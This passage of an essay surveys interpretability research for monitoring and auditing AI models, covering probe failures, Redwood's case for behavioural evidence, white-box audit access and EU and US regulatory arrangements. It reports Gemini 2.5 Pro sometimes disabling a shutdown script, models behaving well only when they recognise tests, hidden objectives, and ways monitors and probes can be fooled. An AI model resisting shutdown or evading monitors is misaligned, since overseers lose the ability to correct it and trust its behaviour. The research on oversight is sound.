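One reason is that the team had hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely, but still faced obstacles after years of work. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with significant errors. When researchers disable one part of a model to see what it does, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, when large models use tools and reason at length.

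The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people, will arrive in two to five years. It thinks researchers easily fool themselves without a measurable task. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as how accurately they reproduced activations, and later concluded that it had learned little from these improvements about whether the tools were useful.

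The team did learn something directly relevant to monitoring from one task. It had predicted that a probe built from a sparse autoencoder's labelled features would perform better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, because people could interpret the labelled features. This prediction was mostly wrong. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ordinary probes, and developing complicated ones only when these fail.

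Reading a model's written reasoning is another simple method it recommends. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was quick and convincing, but it relied on the kind of evidence that became scarcer in Astra.

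Anthropic has also put partial understanding to practical use, notably when Jack Lindsey's team suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind considers that work a model for interpretability researchers, because a simple direction in the activations was enough and nobody had to understand the mechanism. Lindsey's team works a little differently, starting from an interesting question or behaviour and exploring it freely. He finds measurable tasks useful mainly for checking the results at the end.

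Some readers think this kind of pragmatism gives up too much. One reader replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers who have to justify their work by its expected impact will miss the most important discoveries, as Newton and Darwin might have if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another reader answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint that researchers who keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on some task will discard work that produces understanding but does not yet improve a score.

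### When a signal stops working

The most important objection for monitoring is that a signal nobody understands may fail without warning. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI researchers who see no need for theories to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. An engineer who knows only that a hundred similar bridges have stood cannot tell whether the next one would survive a stronger wind.

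A probe that has stopped working still produces scores. If the bank starts accepting applications in Welsh and the scores stay low, the overseer can't tell from them whether the model has invented no payments or the probe doesn't detect invented payments in Welsh applications. Retraining the model can cause the same problem, because the new model may represent the same thing in a different direction. In both cases the number of alarms may fall, which looks like an improvement.

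Google DeepMind describes a related failure that can be present from the start. A lie detector might catch only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking that it should lie. It could then score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions, giving its users no reason to doubt it, and still miss real strategic deception.

The overseer can deal with some of this easily. After the model is retrained, she can run the labelled examples through it and fit a new probe, which takes little computing. She can also mix known cases into the live traffic, for instance by making the model falsely state in Welsh that a payment was missed, and check that the alarm goes off. This shows whether the probe still works without explaining how it works. However, a false statement she forced the model to make may not produce the same internal signals as one it made without being forced.

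The evidence on whether understanding would make a monitor more robust is mixed. Google DeepMind's result with sparse autoencoders is evidence against it, but labelling a feature is much less than explaining a mechanism. Huang and colleagues' other method, which relied on an explanation of a mechanism, still worked on the lira questions where the ordinary probe failed. This suggests that understanding can help when it is correct and concerns the exact computation being monitored. So far, such explanations exist only for simple tasks.

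Even without understanding the whole loan model, the overseer would benefit from knowing what her probe responds to and whether the model has to use that signal whenever it invents a payment. If it does, she can expect the probe to work on kinds of application she has never tested. If the model can invent payments without using that signal, she would know that the monitor could miss them, and she might learn where to put a second probe.

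## Giving regulators and outside auditors evidence they can check

Suppose the bank's overseer has traced how her loan model makes its decisions and is satisfied that applicants' race plays no part in them. A regulator now asks her to show this.

If a researcher gives an auditor a written account of how a model makes decisions, the auditor has only her word for it. If she also teaches him how the mechanism works, he will understand the account but still not know whether it is true of this model. To check it, he would have to disable the parts she identified and see whether the model's decisions change as she predicts. This requires the model's weights and someone who can work with them. He could do the check without understanding her explanation, by running her code and comparing the numbers.

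Behavioural evidence is easier to check than evidence about how a model works internally. If a developer claims that changing the name on an application makes no difference to the model's decision, an auditor can write 500 applications and submit each under two names.

*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of over 400 audit tools, concludes that the tools often focus on evaluation and do little to help auditors communicate results.

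### Whether evidence has to be behavioural

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will rarely persuade people to take costly action. Suppose developers train a tool to report honestly what an AI expects to happen, and it reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident. Nobody can see how, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this would prompt a strong response, such as withdrawing the AI, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. It also doubts that people would respond strongly if a deception probe gave higher scores when the AI got a fake chance to escape.

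Officials may be harder to persuade with a deception probe than jurors are with a DNA match. Few jurors could carry out a DNA test, but laboratories can check the test on samples whose source they already know. Deception probes are harder to check because researchers can try them mostly on models with planted flaws, which may be a poor guide to other models. An official therefore has good reason to doubt the probe, even if she knows nothing about activations.

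Redwood does think internal evidence could be convincing if it also predicted behaviour. For example, developers might read an AI's reasoning, find it malign, and be able to tell from the malign parts what the AI would do next. A tool might also lead auditors to an input on which the AI does something plainly terrible, and then nobody would have to trust the tool. But auditors would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because with enough effort someone might make any model look misaligned.

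The argument helps least in two situations. First, an action may be harmful in a way that people cannot recognise, such as adding a very subtle weakness to security software. Redwood thinks that debate, in which AIs argue about an action in front of human judges, could help people see such problems up to a point, beyond which a misaligned AI could do harm without leaving any evidence that would convince them. Second, a model may not yet have done anything wrong, even though testers have tried to provoke it. Anyone who insists on behavioural evidence then has to wait for the harm to happen. Redwood accepts that internal evidence would be valuable in both situations, but expects it to persuade few people.

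One way to avoid this problem is to agree on the response beforehand. Redwood suggests that a detector's reading might trigger an existing commitment, or even a legally binding contract. For example, a developer and a regulator could agree that a certain score on a certain probe would delay a release by three months. The regulator would still need evidence of how often the probe is wrong, but they could argue about that before either knew which model would be affected.

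### The case for access to internals

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors needed more than black-box access. At the time, developers were publicly known to have given outsiders only black-box access and limited documentation. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

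An auditor who can only send queries cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. If a dangerous request fails, she may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. A developer who knows her tests can also change the model's answers to them without removing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, she could try to make the model fail by altering its activations directly. If it stays safe, she has more assurance than if it had only passed a list of prompts.

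An auditor does not need her own copy of the model. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, she can run any analysis through a controlled interface but cannot take the weights away, which addresses much of the developer's worry about theft.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that queries have the advantages of exposing little of the developer's technology and showing how the system would behave in practice, though they show this less reliably if the model recognises that it is being tested.

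Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability or to set bounds on how biased it is. But they think an auditor needs mechanistic evidence to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without a hidden objective. They do not think interpretability is mature enough to provide this evidence by itself.

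They propose a trial in which a developer claims, for example, that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations
- an experiment that identifies parts of the model whose removal makes it refuse much less often
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the circuit behind the refusals, appeared during safety training.

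An outside verifier repeats all three inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. The results must meet thresholds fixed in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and the verifier publishes a report whatever the outcome. Seth and Sankarapu think that the probes and smaller versions of the second experiment are already feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The full procedure is not yet feasible on models with more than about 400 billion.

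The trial would give outsiders something they can check, but it would not answer the question that motivates it. The verifier must be able to test the developer's claim on her own examples, and she cannot test for the absence of a hidden objective that way. If she repeated the measurements and got the same results, that would show that the developer had reported them correctly, but the measured parts might not be what keeps the model safe in use. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this problem and add that a developer might train a model to produce the expected readings. They hope that three different checks will be harder to pass than one.

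*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the failures of safety evaluations, argues that findings about the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals can suggest further tests but cannot certify the model's overall safety.

### What an audit of mechanisms would require

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, sets out eight requirements for such an audit. They run from defining what is safe to checking a repair. For the bank's model, the audit would go roughly like this:

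1. Experts in lending define the property to check, such as that race has no influence on decisions.
2. Technical auditors find the circuits relevant to that property and confirm by experiment that they have the right ones.
3. The auditors translate their findings into terms that lending experts use, and estimate how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.
4. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

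According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot find the relevant circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate what they find into an expert's concepts while measuring how much the translation covers.

The lack of a coverage measure is especially serious for a regulator. Suppose an explanation that does not include race accounts for nine in ten of a model's loan decisions. The model could still be using race in the rest, and without an estimate of coverage the regulator would not know that the explanation left any decisions out.

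Researchers have sometimes proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism, so auditors also need a way to settle these disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a shared platform where researchers would post replications, partial results and criticisms at any time. Experts would turn the practices that worked into guidelines, and other systems would track which arguments each claim depends on. Before relying on an explanation, an outside auditor could then check whether anyone had challenged it.

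### Internal evidence in audit reports

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, expect certifiers and insurers to use evidence about a model's mechanisms, but warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) shows how this might happen. In the study, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote audit reports on 60 passages from laws and other AI policies. Each report had to identify the issues in a passage and cite evidence for its findings.

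Yoo kept the passages, instructions and auditor the same and changed only the accompanying evidence. The ten versions produced 600 reports in all. Some versions included internal evidence from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, such as labelled sparse autoencoder features and logit lens results. One version deliberately paired each passage with internal evidence from a different case.

Reviewers compared the reports from four of the versions with summaries they had written beforehand. They scored each report from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better except on misuse of evidence, where lower is better.

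| Evidence given with the passage | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and quotations from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10.1 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 | – |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 9.7 |

Giving the auditor internal evidence made it cite much more, but its reports were no more accurate and stuck less closely to the passage. When the evidence came from the wrong case, the auditor cited it almost as often as evidence from the right one. Of the 60 reports written with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could get the policy right from the passage, then support its conclusion with irrelevant readings. It warned that its evidence was weak in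 only 3 of those 39 reports.

When it had all the kinds of internal evidence, it cited 93 per cent of the available sparse autoencoder entries, which have readable labels, but only 3 per cent of those from steering. Yoo also intervened on Gemma's activations to see which of them affected its answers to simple questions about policy wording. The effects appeared in only a few layers and for one of the two kinds of question, and they disappeared when the prompt was framed differently. The experiments therefore supported far less than a reader would infer from the labels.

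The study provides little information on whether internal evidence can help with auditing a model. The reports were about policy passages, and Gemma's activations could hardly add to what was in the passages. The misuse scores also exaggerate the contrast, because a report without internal evidence has none to misuse. Reports with both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful, but they came with about 23 items of evidence instead of 3, so the amount may have mattered more than the kind. And the auditor was a small language model, so human auditors might do better.

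Yoo's method of deliberately supplying the wrong evidence is still useful to anyone who receives such reports. A regulator could give an auditor readings from a different model without saying so. If the auditor reached the same conclusion with the same confidence, the regulator would know that the readings had not supported it.

### What outsiders can obtain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with risks of large-scale harm. A code of practice describes one way to comply, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can choose another. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among those that have signed the code, but Meta has not signed it.

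In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, developers promise to give evaluators adequate access to their models. This includes, "as appropriate", model internals (activations and gradients) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators on the same terms, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

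The phrase "as appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest three levels of access that would match the standards mentioned in the code. The lowest allows only queries and basic information, and might be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to internals and much more information about the model. The highest gives full access to internals, and might suit a model with far greater abilities than its predecessors. On this reading, a developer could sometimes comply without showing evaluators any internals.

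Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and that some of them asked about independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. The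 Act allows it to request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This could cover a model's internals, though the Act doesn't name them. The office may have too few staff to use that access widely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else receives them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside body checks the result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)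 reported in September that the government had not published the framework it finalised in August. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework covers models' internal workings.

A separate US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The announcement does not mention access to activations or weights. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five leading US developers take part, but that the centre has no permanent legal basis. Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary access, and Seth and Sankarapu describe what developers give such institutes as overwhelmingly behavioural.

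| Arrangement | Do outsiders get access to internals? |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluations under the EU code | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Evaluations by the EU's AI Office | Possibly, since the Act allows technical access of several kinds |
| US tests of hacking ability | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished |
| CAISI agreements | Not mentioned in its announcement |
| Voluntary testing by the UK's AISI | Mostly not |

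### A regulator deciding on release

Behavioural evidence alone is often enough for a regulator to justify blocking a model's release. If a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, the regulator can show the output to a minister or a court, and the decision doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

Allowing a release is harder for a regulator, because she needs some assurance about what the model will not do. For ordinary failures, an error rate from tests that resemble real use may be enough, but it is not enough if the model might recognise the tests and behave well only because it is being tested. She then needs evidence about the model's mechanisms, and she needs it more than an auditor or a customer does, because a mistake could cause great harm before anyone could correct it.

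Nobody can currently give a regulator an explanation of a model complete enough to rule out a hidden objective. Barez and colleagues recommend treating mechanistic interpretability as one layer of protection among several, not as a guarantee. A regulator could use signals from inside the model to decide what to test next, demand more realistic tests, and limit who may use the model at first. But she would not have enough evidence to say she had verified that the model has no hidden objective.

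### An auditor certifying a hiring or lending system

An auditor who certifies a system for one purpose mainly needs error rates. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. For a lending system, the auditor might compare how often it refuses creditworthy people in different groups.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each of two groups, and the model wrongly refuses 4 per cent of one and 6 per cent of the other. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.9. She has some evidence of unequal treatment, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. She could halve the margin of error by testing four times as many applicants, but an account of the model's circuits would not reduce it.

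An auditor certifying a bank's lending model should choose the test cases herself, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them. Her certificate should apply only to the version she tested and the kind of applicants it will receive. If the model has fair outputs but biased internals, like the one in the mortgage study, she could use internal evidence to anticipate problems after retraining or in another use. But if the bank has to repeat the audit whenever the model or its applicants change, error rates should reveal most of the harm that the certificate is supposed to prevent.

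### A person owed an explanation

An error rate is of little use to an applicant who has been refused a loan. If the model wrongly refuses 40 applicants in 10,000, he wants to know whether he is one of the 40. He needs the facts that decided his case so that he can correct a mistake, challenge the decision or improve his chances next time.

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about some automated decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that companies using AI agents will comply mainly by reconstructing what information the system had, which steps it took, who approved them and what resulted. It says a transcript of the model's reasoning is less likely to serve as the explanation. A lender that refused a loan, for example, could tell the applicant which credit score the model used and what score would have been enough.

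A bank that rejects an applicant can truthfully cite his credit score and still mislead him, because the model might also have approved him if he had lived in a different postcode. Someone could discover this by changing other fields in his application. But Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box explanation methods do not reliably identify causes, and that a dishonest company can manipulate them. Evidence from inside the model might therefore help someone check the bank's explanation, particularly if the application included a long written statement, which is hard to vary one fact at a time. The applicant has no access to the model, so a regulator or auditor would have to make that check for him.
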